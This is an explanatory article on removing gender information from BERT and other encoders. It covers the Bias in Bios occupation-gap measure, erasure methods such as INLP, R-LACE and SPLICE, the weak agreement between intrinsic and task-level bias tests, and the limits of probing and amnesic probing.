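Removing gender from BERT's vectors can make a system treat men and women more equally, but not reliably. Researchers usually test this with a classifier that predicts people's occupations from short biographies. With frozen BERT, removing one direction narrows the gap between men and women by about a quarter. With fine-tuned BERT, the gap hardly changes, even though linear classifiers can no longer recover gender. Bias tests on the model itself predict these results poorly. One debiasing method improved BERT's scores on three such tests but made it more biased on three tasks.

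### Biographies and the true-positive-rate gap

For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, as in "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse", and kept 28 common occupations, ranging from rappers, with 1,406 biographies, to professors, with 118,400. A classifier predicts each person's occupation from the biography without its first sentence. The dataset takes each person's gender from the pronouns in the text, so it includes only men and women.

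The task resembles one step in online recruiting, where software looks for people in a given profession. It isn't a hiring decision, but a system that fails to recognise a surgeon can't suggest her for a surgeon's job. For each occupation, the true-positive-rate gap is

gap = share of the women recognised − share of the men recognised

The simplest of De-Arteaga and colleagues' three classifiers uses only which words occur in a biography. It correctly identified 54.5% of the female surgeons and 71% of the male ones, a gap of 16.5 percentage points. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. Out of 1,000 surgeons, the classifier would therefore correctly identify about 80 of the 146 women and 606 of the 854 men, so women would make up 11.6% of the surgeons identified. If those surgeons became the next pool of candidates and the two rates stayed the same, women's share would fall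 to 9.2% after the second round.

Later studies combine the 28 gaps into their root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared gap. Gaps of −0.165 and 0.05 give 0.12. Squaring prevents gaps in opposite directions from cancelling out, but it also makes chance errors add up, so even a perfectly fair classifier would score above zero. The test set contains only about 350 rappers. If 35 of them were women and the classifier's true recognition rate for these women was 70%, chance alone would typically shift the measured rate by about 8 points.

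A second measure is the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women. It was between 0.82 and 0.86 for the three original classifiers, which means they tended to miss women in mostly male occupations and men in mostly female ones. A classifier with tiny gaps can still have a high correlation, because the measure doesn't depend on the overall size of the gaps.

### Occupation prediction after erasure

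INLP and R-LACE remove gender from BERT's [CLS] vectors. In the R-LACE paper, Ravfogel and colleagues retrained an occupation classifier's output layer on the modified vectors and measured how the removal affected the classifier.

| BERT | Directions removed | Occupations correct | Gap | Correlation with share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | none | 79.1% | 0.145 | 0.813 |
| Frozen | 1 with R-LACE | 78.9% | 0.109 | 0.680 |
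| Frozen | 100 with R-LACE | 77.3% | 0.102 | 0.615 |
| Frozen | 100 with INLP | 71.9% | 0.099 | 0.604 |
| Fine-tuned | none | 85.1% | 0.123 | 0.810 |
| Fine-tuned | 1 with R-LACE | 85.1% | 0.117 | 0.794 |
| Fine-tuned | 100 with INLP | 85.0% | 0.113 | 0.797 |

In frozen BERT, removing one R-LACE direction achieved most of the reduction in the gender gap while barely reducing accuracy. Removing 100 INLP directions narrowed the gap slightly more, but accuracy fell by 7 points. Lower accuracy can itself reduce the gap. For example, a classifier that labels everyone a professor has no gap, because it labels all professors correctly and everyone else incorrectly, whatever their gender. The small extra reduction from removing 100 directions may therefore not be a gain in fairness.

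In fine-tuned BERT, removing one R-LACE direction reduced the average gap by 0.006, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.011 between five runs. The gap's correlation with the share of women hardly changed either. Training BERT to hide gender from a second network didn't help, and the resulting models had gaps of 0.124 and 0.128.

The earlier INLP experiment, in which Ravfogel and colleagues removed 300 directions from frozen BERT, had more favourable results. The gap fell from 0.184 to 0.095 and the correlation from 0.883 to 0.470, while accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. However, gaps from different papers are not directly comparable. The gap before removal was 0.039 larger in the INLP experiment than in the R-LACE experiment, and that difference is as large as the effect of removing one R-LACE direction.

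Several different methods leave a similar gap in frozen BERT. Removing the 300 INLP directions left a gap of 0.095, and steering with MiMiC left 0.093. In the 2026 comparison by Simai and colleagues, the best method left 0.105. Some of the remaining gap may be chance error, and some probably comes from information that these methods don't target.

### Why a gap remains

Linear erasure gives women and men the same average vector across all occupations, but the gap compares women and men within one occupation. An erasure that keeps the jobs distinguishable can even create a gender difference within one of them, as in the example with nurses and surgeons. In the INLP paper, Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier with no access to gender does not in general have equal true-positive rates, although the two occurred together in their experiments.

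Words other than names and pronouns can also distinguish men from women in the same occupation. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, titles such as "Mr" and "Ms", and pronouns from the biographies. They then trained new classifiers to predict gender from the remaining text, using equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. The classifiers were right for 65.5% to 68.2% of people, while guessing would be right for 50%. The most informative remaining words were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". The deletions reduced the gaps in occupation prediction, but large gaps remained for some occupations.

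De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that men and women may present themselves differently or specialise in different areas. Suppose female surgeons write more about patient care and teaching, and male surgeons write more about operations. A classifier may then mistake more of the women for physicians, even if it can't tell that they are women. Removing a gender direction doesn't help, because "patient care" is also legitimate evidence about a person's job.

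The training data determine how much weight the classifier gives to such words. Only about 15% of the software engineers in the biographies are women, so any phrase more common in women's biographies becomes evidence against "software engineer". In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) removed this imbalance by fine-tuning RoBERTa on a smaller set of biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell from 0.76 to 0.32, although gender was still about as easy to recover from the vectors.

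The two experiments show that reducing either recoverable gender information or unequal treatment need not reduce the other. Erasing gender from fine-tuned BERT prevented linear classifiers from recovering it but barely changed the gap. In RoBERTa, balanced training data made the classifier's errors depend much less on gender, even though the gender information remained.

The improvement in RoBERTa came largely from the output layer. When Orgad and colleagues kept the fine-tuned encoder but retrained the output layer on the original, unbalanced data, the correlation rose again to 0.70. When they left RoBERTa frozen and trained only an output layer on balanced data, the correlation was 0.15. This fits the formula for linear predictors, in which the effect of gender depends on the predictor's weights as well as on the vector.

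Fine-tuned BERT may also use pronouns in earlier layers, so that "she" has already made a biography look more like a nurse's before the erasure. One can check this directly by swapping the pronouns and seeing whether the predicted occupation changes. When De-Arteaga and colleagues did this with their three classifiers, none of which used BERT, between 4.6% and 12.2% of the predictions changed. The same test on fine-tuned BERT after erasure would show how much of the remaining gap comes from explicit gender rather than other words.

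### Do bias tests on a model predict bias in a task?

Measuring the gap requires a finished classifier and data that record people's gender. It is much easier to test the model itself, for example by comparing its vectors or its probabilities for stereotypical sentences. Researchers call these tests intrinsic and tests on a task extrinsic. Since 2020, evidence has accumulated that the two often disagree. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes in its literature review that an intrinsic score can change while behaviour in a task stays the same.

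The first systematic comparison used static word vectors. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, examined the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). For each gendered word, this test computes

association = average cosine with career words − average cosine with family words

The score is the average association of male words minus that of female words, divided by the standard deviation. Other versions replace career and family with science and art, or with mathematics and art.

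The researchers trained word vectors and made some versions less biased and others more biased, either by selecting the training sentences or by moving the finished vectors. They then used these versions in systems for two tasks, working out whom a pronoun refers to and detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. They checked whether a higher WEAT score went with a larger gap between groups.

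No relationship held across all the conditions. For pronouns, there was a moderate positive correlation with vectors from the word2vec training algorithm, but none with vectors from fastText, which also uses parts of words. For hate speech in English, the share of hateful tweets that the system detected correlated positively with WEAT when the researchers had moved the finished vectors, but negatively when they had selected the sentences. In Spanish, there was no positive correlation overall for bias against either women or migrants.

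Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues chose not to test removing gender directions. They expected it to improve WEAT scores without changing the results of a task, because words with similar stereotypes stay close together after the removal.

Part of the disagreement came from mismatched word lists. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT lists taken from the task data. Correlations rose to moderate or high for pronouns but stayed low or absent for hate speech. Even where the correlation was strong, a WEAT score of zero corresponded to a difference of about 0.1 in F1 between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. So a good intrinsic score doesn't rule out bias in the task, even when both concern the same words.

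### A debiased BERT, tested twice

A comparison for BERT comes from a method whose inventors later tested it again. Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, fine-tuned encoders so that the vectors of stereotyped words, such as "doctor" and "nurse", would be at right angles to the vectors of gendered words. For each layer, they made the following quantity as small as possible:

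0.2 × [sum of (v·x)²] + 0.8 × [sum of |y − y_old|²]

In the first sum, x is the vector of a stereotyped word in a sentence and v is the average vector of a gendered word, such as "she". The second sum penalises any change to the original vector of any word in a sentence that contains a gendered word.

The method pushes "doctor" away from both "she" and "he" rather than from the difference between them, so it also pushes "doctor" away from whatever the two words have in common. With the six gendered words from the earlier example, the sum of (v·x)² for a vector (x₁, x₂) is 64x₁² + 6x₂². The penalty on the horizontal coordinate, which is unrelated to gender, is more than ten times as heavy as the penalty on gender. BERT's vectors have a large common component, so this problem probably affects BERT too.

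Kaneko and Bollegala's own control is consistent with this concern. They mixed the gendered and stereotyped words, chose both groups at random from the mix, and repeated the procedure. The table compares the results for BERT. The first measure is the average size of three scores on SEAT, which applies WEAT to short sentences. The second is the average probability BERT assigns to the label "neutral" for pairs of sentences such as "The accountant ate a bagel" and "The man ate a bagel". Neutral means that neither sentence follows from or contradicts the other.

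| Version of BERT | SEAT (ideal: 0) | Neutral (ideal: 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.68 | 82.3% |
| Debiased | 0.46 | 87.8% |
| Random choice of words | 0.51 | 85.8% |

The random version produced about three quarters of the improvement on SEAT and almost two thirds of the improvement on the second test. Kaneko and Bollegala conclude that the choice of words is essential, because the random version worked less well on other encoders. For BERT, however, much of the benefit seems to come from something other than separating stereotypes from gender. The method also made some encoders worse at language tasks. RoBERTa's average score on five tasks fell from 80.6 to 68.7, while BERT's fell only from 75.8 to 74.9.

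A year later, in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) applied this method and two others to seven encoders from the BERT family. The second method continued training on text with the genders swapped, and the third used more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Including the originals, they had 28 models. They scored each one on three intrinsic tests and, after fine-tuning, on three tasks: predicting occupations from the biographies, judging how similar two sentences are, and the neutral-sentence test.

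For BERT-base, the 2021 method reduced bias on all three intrinsic tests but increased it on all three tasks. Across models and methods, bias generally decreased on the intrinsic tests and the similarity task but tended to increase on the other two tasks.

The result on neutral sentences need not contradict the earlier paper, which measured how often BERT was neutral rather than the difference between sentences with male and female words. If BERT is neutral for 80% of both kinds of sentence before debiasing, and for 95% of one and 85% of the other afterwards, it is neutral more often, but the difference has grown from zero to 10 percentage points.

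Kaneko and colleagues then computed Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and −1 if they put them in reverse order. The three intrinsic scores, measured before fine-tuning, had correlations of −0.02, −0.17 and −0.20 with bias in occupation prediction. At −0.20, the two tests give the same answer about which of two models is more biased only 40% of the time. The correlations were little better when the scores were measured after fine-tuning, at 0.24, −0.17 and 0.11. The strongest correlation in the study was 0.53, between StereoSet and the similarity task. The 28 models are four versions each of seven encoders, so they provide less evidence than 28 unrelated models would.

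Kaneko and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuning data. All three datasets contain more male words than female ones, and bias scores rose during fine-tuning in both the original and the debiased models. Relearning bias from this data can explain why the benefits of debiasing disappear, but not why a debiased model ends up more biased than the original. In some cases the debiased model was already more biased early in fine-tuning, so the debiasing itself may have had side effects.

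Other studies are more positive. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reduced bias while training an encoder on one task, then replaced the output layer and fine-tuned the encoder on another task without further bias reduction. It reports that the benefits can carry over to the new task. Kaneko and colleagues object that the evidence on gender stereotypes came from one model and two datasets. Unlike theirs, the method reduces bias in an actual task from the start, rather than in the model's vectors or word probabilities.

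*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) fine-tuned five language models on the biographies and found that some intrinsic tests, including a variant of WEAT, correlated strongly with the bias in their predictions. But with five models, a correlation must reach about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, and the study compared many tests. The LSTM experiment by van der Wal and colleagues gives stronger evidence of a causal link, but it measured bias in the network's sentence vectors, not in decisions about people.

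### When recoverable gender is informative

Orgad and colleagues found one task in which an intrinsic measure worked well. They fine-tuned RoBERTa many times on differently modified training data. For each fine-tuned model, they trained a probe to recover gender from the model's vectors and measured compression, which is higher when the vectors make gender easier to predict. A compression of 4 means that someone who has the vectors can record the gender labels in roughly a quarter of the space they would need without them.

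Compression explained 82% of the variation in the performance gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences in pronoun resolution, but only about 5% of the variation in the true-positive-rate gaps in occupation prediction. The latter figure rose to 45% after the researchers retrained the output layers on the original data, which undid the improvements that came only from the output layer. CEAT, a version of WEAT for encoders, explained at most 36% of the variation on any measure in pronoun resolution and 8% in occupation prediction.

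The high figure for pronouns needs some caution because the models fall into two clusters, depending on whether their training data included gender-swapped copies. Models trained without these copies had an average compression of about 2 and a performance gap of about 7 points, while those trained with them had a compression of about 1.5 and a gap of about 2.4 points. Anything else that the swapped copies changed would correlate with the gap just as well.

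In the pronoun task, the probe also had to predict the stereotypical gender of a job word after the researchers had masked the pronouns, whereas in the biographies it had to predict the actual gender of the person described. It makes sense that the first measure is more closely related to bias, because an encoder can represent that a surgeon is a woman without associating surgery with men.

Orgad and colleagues recommend compression as an indicator of gender bias, but it seems to work only with closely matched data. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated the correlation test using one dataset for compression and another for the task. Compression then explained only 2.5% of the variation.

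### Problems with the benchmarks

Some of the disagreement comes from how the intrinsic tests are built. StereoSet compares the probabilities of the words that differ between two sentences. Kaneko and colleagues point out that a model may give "John" a higher probability than "Mary" just because "John" is more common in its training text. The original score for CrowS-Pairs, another collection of sentence pairs, was designed to avoid this by comparing the probabilities of the words that the two sentences share. But these words are masked one at a time, so the model scores only incomplete sentences. Kaneko and Bollegala proposed a third score, which uses the complete sentence and gives more weight to words that receive more attention.

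The tests also give conflicting results. Meade and colleagues applied four debiasing methods to BERT and scored the results on three benchmarks. The ideal score on two of them, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, is 50%.

| Method | SEAT (ideal: 0) | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.620 | 60.28% | 57.25% |
| Training on gender-swapped text | 0.722 | 59.61% | 56.11% |
| More dropout | 0.765 | 60.66% | 55.34% |
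| Removing a gender subspace | 0.434 | 59.37% | 52.29% |
| INLP | 0.204 | 57.25% | 51.15% |

Both methods that remove directions improved all three scores, and INLP did best on each. The two methods based on further training improved the CrowS-Pairs score but made SEAT worse, and their StereoSet scores differ by only about a point. A developer would consider dropout a success based on CrowS-Pairs alone but would reject it based on either of the other tests. The results conflict even more clearly for GPT-2, an older text-writing model. It showed no significant gender bias on SEAT, but its StereoSet score of 62.65% was higher than BERT's.

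Meade and colleagues add that both sentence collections came from North American crowd workers, so they may miss stereotypes from other places. Scores can also vary between training runs of the same model. They stress that these benchmarks can provide evidence of bias but can't show that a model is free of it. They didn't test whether any of the methods made decisions about people fairer.

Translating bias tests causes further problems. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that an existing Spanish version of WEAT kept names such as "Amy", which are uncommon in Spanish and suggest a higher social class. Nearly all its nouns for both science and art were also grammatically feminine, including *ciencia* ("science") and *escultura* ("sculpture"). Words with the same grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors, so the results would have partly reflected grammar. The researchers replaced many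 of these nouns with adjectives that have masculine and feminine forms, such as *científico* and *científica* ("scientific").

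## Does a changed prediction show that the model was using gender?

If a prediction changes when researchers remove a gender direction, the model may have been using gender. But the direction may also contain information about something else, such as occupation, and any large change to a model's vectors can disturb its output. Researchers can test for these other explanations by removing random directions, restoring the removed information or changing the gender in the text. An unchanged prediction is inconclusive too, because BERT may have used gender in an earlier layer or may rebuild it in a later one.

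### What a probe shows

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict gender from a model's vectors. If it succeeds, the vectors probably contain gender information, but the model doesn't necessarily use it. A powerful probe may also succeed by memorising each word's label.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure memorisation. For probes that predict parts of speech, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising individual words and memorising their labels. The probe's selectivity is

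selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On vectors from ELMo, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones right, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% of the real tags right but also 92.8% of the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The larger probe's high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. A probe with 10 hidden units still got 97.2% of the real tags right, and its selectivity was higher, at 16.6.

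*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks are unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the best model is one that only memorises. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control that preserves more of the real task. Its probes predict whether copying a vector from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Success depends partly on the vector's position in the reasoning, so one control shuffles the real labels among vectors from the same position. Researchers could similarly shuffle gender labels among people with the same occupation. A probe that did equally well on the shuffled labels would be detecting occupation, not gender.

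Klein and colleagues tested their Dutch classifier on words that were not in its training set, so memorisation is not a serious concern. Correlated information is harder to rule out. Amini and colleagues trained probes to predict a noun's gender from a vector for the whole Spanish sentence. The probes were right more than 90% of the time on ordinary sentences, but only about 60% of the time when the test set also included copies of the sentences with the noun's gender changed. The probes had apparently relied on the topics in which masculine and feminine nouns tend to occur.

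Even a reliable probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) tested BERT on sentences such as "The skater that the officers love ___ happy", where it has to choose between "is" and "are". At every layer, probes could detect whether a word was inside the clause "that the officers love". But altering this information in the blank's vector changed BERT's errors as expected only in the middle layers. In layer 7 of BERT-base, making the blank look as if it were inside the clause raised the probability of the wrong verb by 14 percentage points.

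### Other reasons for a changed prediction

A gender direction can contain other information because men and women differ on average in more than gender. In the earlier example with nurses and surgeons, the difference between women's and men's average vectors came entirely from their jobs. Removing this "gender direction" would change job predictions without removing anything specific to gender.

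Removing a direction can also damage the model's predictions in general, because any direction may contain information the model needs. The usual check is to remove the same number of random directions. If this has just as large an effect, there is no evidence that the model was using gender. Bhardwaj and colleagues' emotion study has no such control. In the experiment with "is" and "are", Ravfogel and colleagues altered ten random subspaces in the same way, which caused only small changes that didn't fit the expected pattern.

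Removing the same number of random directions as gender directions may not change the vectors by the same amount. A random direction accounts for an average of 1/768, or about 0.13%, of a BERT vector's squared length. If a gender direction accounts for 2%, removing it changes the vector about 15 times as much, measured by squared distance. A stricter control would use directions along which the vectors have components as large as those along the gender directions.

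Finally, removal can produce vectors unlike any that BERT computes from real text. Suppose men's vectors score about 4 along the gender direction and women's about 6. Removal sets every score to 0, so later layers receive vectors they weren't trained on, and their output may tell us little about how they normally use gender.

Changing the text avoids this problem, because BERT then computes every vector from an actual sentence. If a prediction changes when "she" replaces "he", the model is responding to the gendered word. This doesn't identify the direction responsible, so it is useful to alter the vectors as well, as Amini and colleagues did with their average gender shift. The shift reproduced much of the effect of rewriting the sentence. This is better evidence than a changed prediction alone, because it shows that the output changes much as it does when the text changes. Amini and colleagues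 warn that it is hard, perhaps impossible, to be sure that altering vectors directly changes only the intended property.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues combined removal with two of these checks in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They studied grammar and named entities (such as people and places) rather than gender in BERT-base, but the method applies to any property with labels. They masked a word, used INLP to remove one property from the blank's last-layer vector, and had BERT's output layer predict the word from what remained.

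For the first check, they removed the same number of random directions. For the second, they restored the missing information by attaching 32 numbers that represented the correct label, then retrained the output layer. The table shows the percentage of masked words that BERT predicted correctly in each case, and a probe's accuracy before removal.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Words: original | Property removed | Random removal | Label restored |
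|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 820 | 71.2 | 57.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 20.5 |
| Part of speech (45 types) | 675 | 78.3 | 57.0 | 6.0 | 24.7 | 59.5 |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 240 | 84.4 | 57.0 | 33.3 | 54.6 | 66.5 |
| Named entities | 95 | 90.7 | 57.7 | 48.4 | 56.9 | 60.4 |
| Start of a phrase | 35 | 85.5 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 57.5 | 61.0 |
| End of a phrase | 52 | 83.2 | 57.7 | 56.2 | 57.3 | 60.8 |

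Removing the directions for the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy by 23.7 points, compared with 2.4 points for random directions, so most of the loss came from which directions were removed. The experiment is uninformative for grammatical roles because 820 directions were removed from a space with only 768 dimensions, which left nothing whether the directions were chosen or random.

The probes detected the starts and ends of phrases well, but removing this information hardly affected word prediction. In a version of the experiment without masking, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was only about 0.09. This estimate is very imprecise because it is based on just six properties, but the phrase results alone show that a probe can detect information accurately even when removing that information has little effect on the output.

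The type of error is also informative. After part-of-speech information was removed, BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and" in one sentence and "final" instead of "a" in another. Of about 12,700 articles and similar words, conjunctions and punctuation marks in the test, BERT predicted a noun or verb in place of 200 before the removal and 3,982 afterwards. General damage would be less likely to produce such a specific pattern. A comparable test for gender would check whether removing gender information makes BERT confuse "he" with "she" but not "is" with "are".

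Restoring the label raised accuracy above its original level in most cases, because the label gives BERT new information about the hidden word. A fair comparison would therefore give unmodified BERT the same labels. Elazar and colleagues did this only for words that were not masked, where the labels improved unmodified BERT by three to four points. This is close to the result after removal and restoration for the 12 parts of speech.

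### When removal takes out the wrong feature

INLP takes its directions from probes, so it can remove the wrong information if a probe relies on the wrong feature. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can happen even if gender has a separate coordinate that identifies everyone's gender correctly.

Suppose each vector has two coordinates. The first is positive for nurses and negative for surgeons, and the second is positive for women and negative for men.

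| Group | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Male surgeons | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Female surgeons | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Male nurses | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

A gender classifier could use the second coordinate alone, which would put the nearest groups at a distance of 1 from its boundary. The direction (1, 1) puts all four groups about 1.41 from the boundary. A support vector machine maximizes the distance to the nearest groups, so it learns (1, 1), which depends as much on the job as on gender. INLP then removes that direction.

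Suppose a job classifier uses only the first coordinate and therefore ignores gender. Before the removal, it classifies everyone correctly. Afterwards, it still classifies male nurses and female surgeons correctly, but it can't distinguish female nurses from male surgeons. The removal has changed the predictions of a fair classifier and made it unfair, although it never used gender.

Restoring the gender label would not reveal the mistake. If a retrained classifier were given each person's gender, it could classify women with a first coordinate of 0 as nurses and men with a first coordinate of 0 as surgeons, and would again be right about everyone. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that restoring the label may help a model compensate for losing unrelated information.

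Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on four datasets, including sentiment analysis data. INLP removed more of the information needed for a task when the task correlated more strongly with the property being removed. Eventually the classifier could only guess. When the original classifier did not use the property, removal either made it use the property or reduced its accuracy. They conclude that a drop in accuracy in amnesic probing is not reliable evidence that the model was using the property.

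Later erasure methods, such as the mean projection and LEACE, avoid part of this problem because they use the difference between the group means instead of a classifier's weights. If the four groups in the example are the same size, the means are (0, 2) for women and (0, −2) for men. The difference is vertical, so removing that direction leaves every job prediction unchanged.

But if 80% of the women are nurses and 80% of the men are surgeons, the means are (0.6, 1.4) and (−0.6, −1.4), and the difference between them tilts towards the job axis. After a mean projection, the job classifier still classifies all four groups correctly, but its score for female nurses falls from 1 to about 0.48. The newer methods do less damage than INLP, but they also remove some of the information that correlates with gender in the data.

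### Why an unchanged prediction is weak evidence

A model may have finished using a piece of information before the layer where researchers remove it. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about where phrases start and end from BERT's last layer, its word predictions hardly changed. Removing this information had the largest effect in the middle layers, at layers 5 and 7 for phrase starts and at layer 6 for phrase ends. Earlier use may also explain why removing gender from the final vectors of fine-tuned BERT barely changed the gap in occupation predictions.

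Later layers can rebuild information removed from an earlier one, but how much they rebuild depends on the input and on which layer it was removed from. Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time and trained new probes on the layers after it. In text without masked words, the probes were 6 to 13 points less accurate than normal after removal from one of the first seven layers, and 17 to 46 points less accurate after removal from a higher layer. For masked words, however, the information was harder to recover after an early removal.

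The model could also use gender nonlinearly, which linear removal doesn't prevent. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore take a positive result as evidence that a feature affects the output, but urge more caution with negative results.

### Stereotypes that survive removal

Removing a gender direction from a set of word vectors can leave the words' stereotypes largely intact, because words with similar stereotypes stay close together. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed this for static vectors debiased with the 2016 method. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to male ones, but it was still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

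Gonen and Goldberg selected the 500 words that leaned most strongly female and the 500 that leaned most strongly male before the gender direction was removed. A clustering algorithm that was not given these leanings then sorted the words into two groups. The groups matched the original leanings for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the removal. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original leanings of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3%. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction is a good indicator of bias but does not contain all of it.

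Removing a better gender direction removes more of the stereotype, but not all of it. R-LACE learned its direction from thousands of words that leaned male or female, instead of the ten word pairs used in the 2016 method. Ravfogel and colleagues found that removing the R-LACE direction from static vectors made the clusters much less distinct. It also lowered the association between gendered names and words for careers and family from 1.69 to 0.78 on WEAT, where 0 is ideal. Removing the main axis of the ten pairs left the score at 1.69, though centring may have spoiled that axis.

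Gonen and Goldberg did not test BERT, and their experiment doesn't transfer directly because BERT gives "nurse" a different vector in each sentence. After R-LACE, the gap in frozen BERT's occupation predictions still tended to follow the share of women in each job. This is indirect evidence of a similar problem, but the gap also depends on the classifier's training data. A direct test would average each job word's vectors over many sentences, remove the gender direction and check whether the words still form male and female clusters.

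### Removing stereotypes but keeping facts

A prediction may also change after removal because the model has lost factual gender, such as the link between "sister" and "she", rather than a stereotype. Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil have tried to remove stereotypes but keep factual gender by changing a model's weights. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLICE, which changes the vectors instead.

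SPLICE requires two scores for each word or text, one for what to remove and one for what to keep. For job words, these can be a stereotype score, which is high for "plumber" and low for "nurse", and a factual score, which is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". Let s be the covariance of the vectors with the stereotype score, which is a vector that shows how each coordinate varies with the score, and let f be the same for the factual score. SPLICE multiplies every centred vector by a matrix P for which

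Ps = 0 and Pf = f

The method uses a matrix that prevents linear predictors from recovering the stereotype score and preserves the covariance with the factual score. Of all the matrices that do both, it uses the one that changes the vectors least on average.

Suppose s = (1, 1) and f = (0, 1). The vector (2, 5) equals 2s + 3f, so SPLICE turns it into 3f, or (0, 3). Ordinary removal along s turns (2, 5) into (−1.5, 1.5). It also changes f to (−0.5, 0.5), which weakens the factual signal. SPLICE can't work if s and f point along the same line, because it would have to delete and preserve the same information.

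Holstege and colleagues tested the method on three Llama models. They changed only the last-layer vectors, not the output layer. For prompts such as "The plumber wanted that", they measured how the ratio of the probabilities of "he" and "she" depended on the two scores. The table shows the factor by which the ratio changes when a score rises by one unit, so 1 means no effect.

| Model | Score | Original | LEACE | SPLICE |
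|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | Fact | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 13B | Fact | 20.20 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | Fact | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both methods greatly reduced the effect of stereotypes and slightly reversed it. SPLICE kept more of the factual effect than LEACE in all three models, but still changed it. The factor rose by more than half in the two Llama 2 models and fell by 29% in Llama 3, although Holstege and colleagues describe it as increased or preserved. SPLICE guarantees only that the covariance in the vectors stays the same, while the prediction also depends on how the output layer uses those vectors.

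They also tested whether the models could identify whom a pronoun refers to, as in "The mechanic gave the clerk a present because he won the lottery." In two of the three models, SPLICE improved accuracy more than LEACE did, especially when the correct answer went against the stereotype. But SPLICE can distort the vectors more than LEACE does, and it sometimes fails when applied to middle layers.

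With BERT, Holstege and colleagues used SPLICE to preserve information about jobs rather than factual gender. They fine-tuned BERT to recognise professors' biographies, using training data in which being a professor was correlated with being male. On test data without this correlation, SPLICE became more accurate than LEACE as the correlation in the training data grew stronger.

This advantage disappears if the developer retrains a linear classifier without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), because Holstege and colleagues proved that SPLICE and LEACE then lead to identical predictions. The choice between them therefore matters most when the predictor stays fixed, as it does when BERT fills in a masked pronoun. SPLICE could be useful there, but the evidence that it separates stereotypes from facts comes only from Llama.
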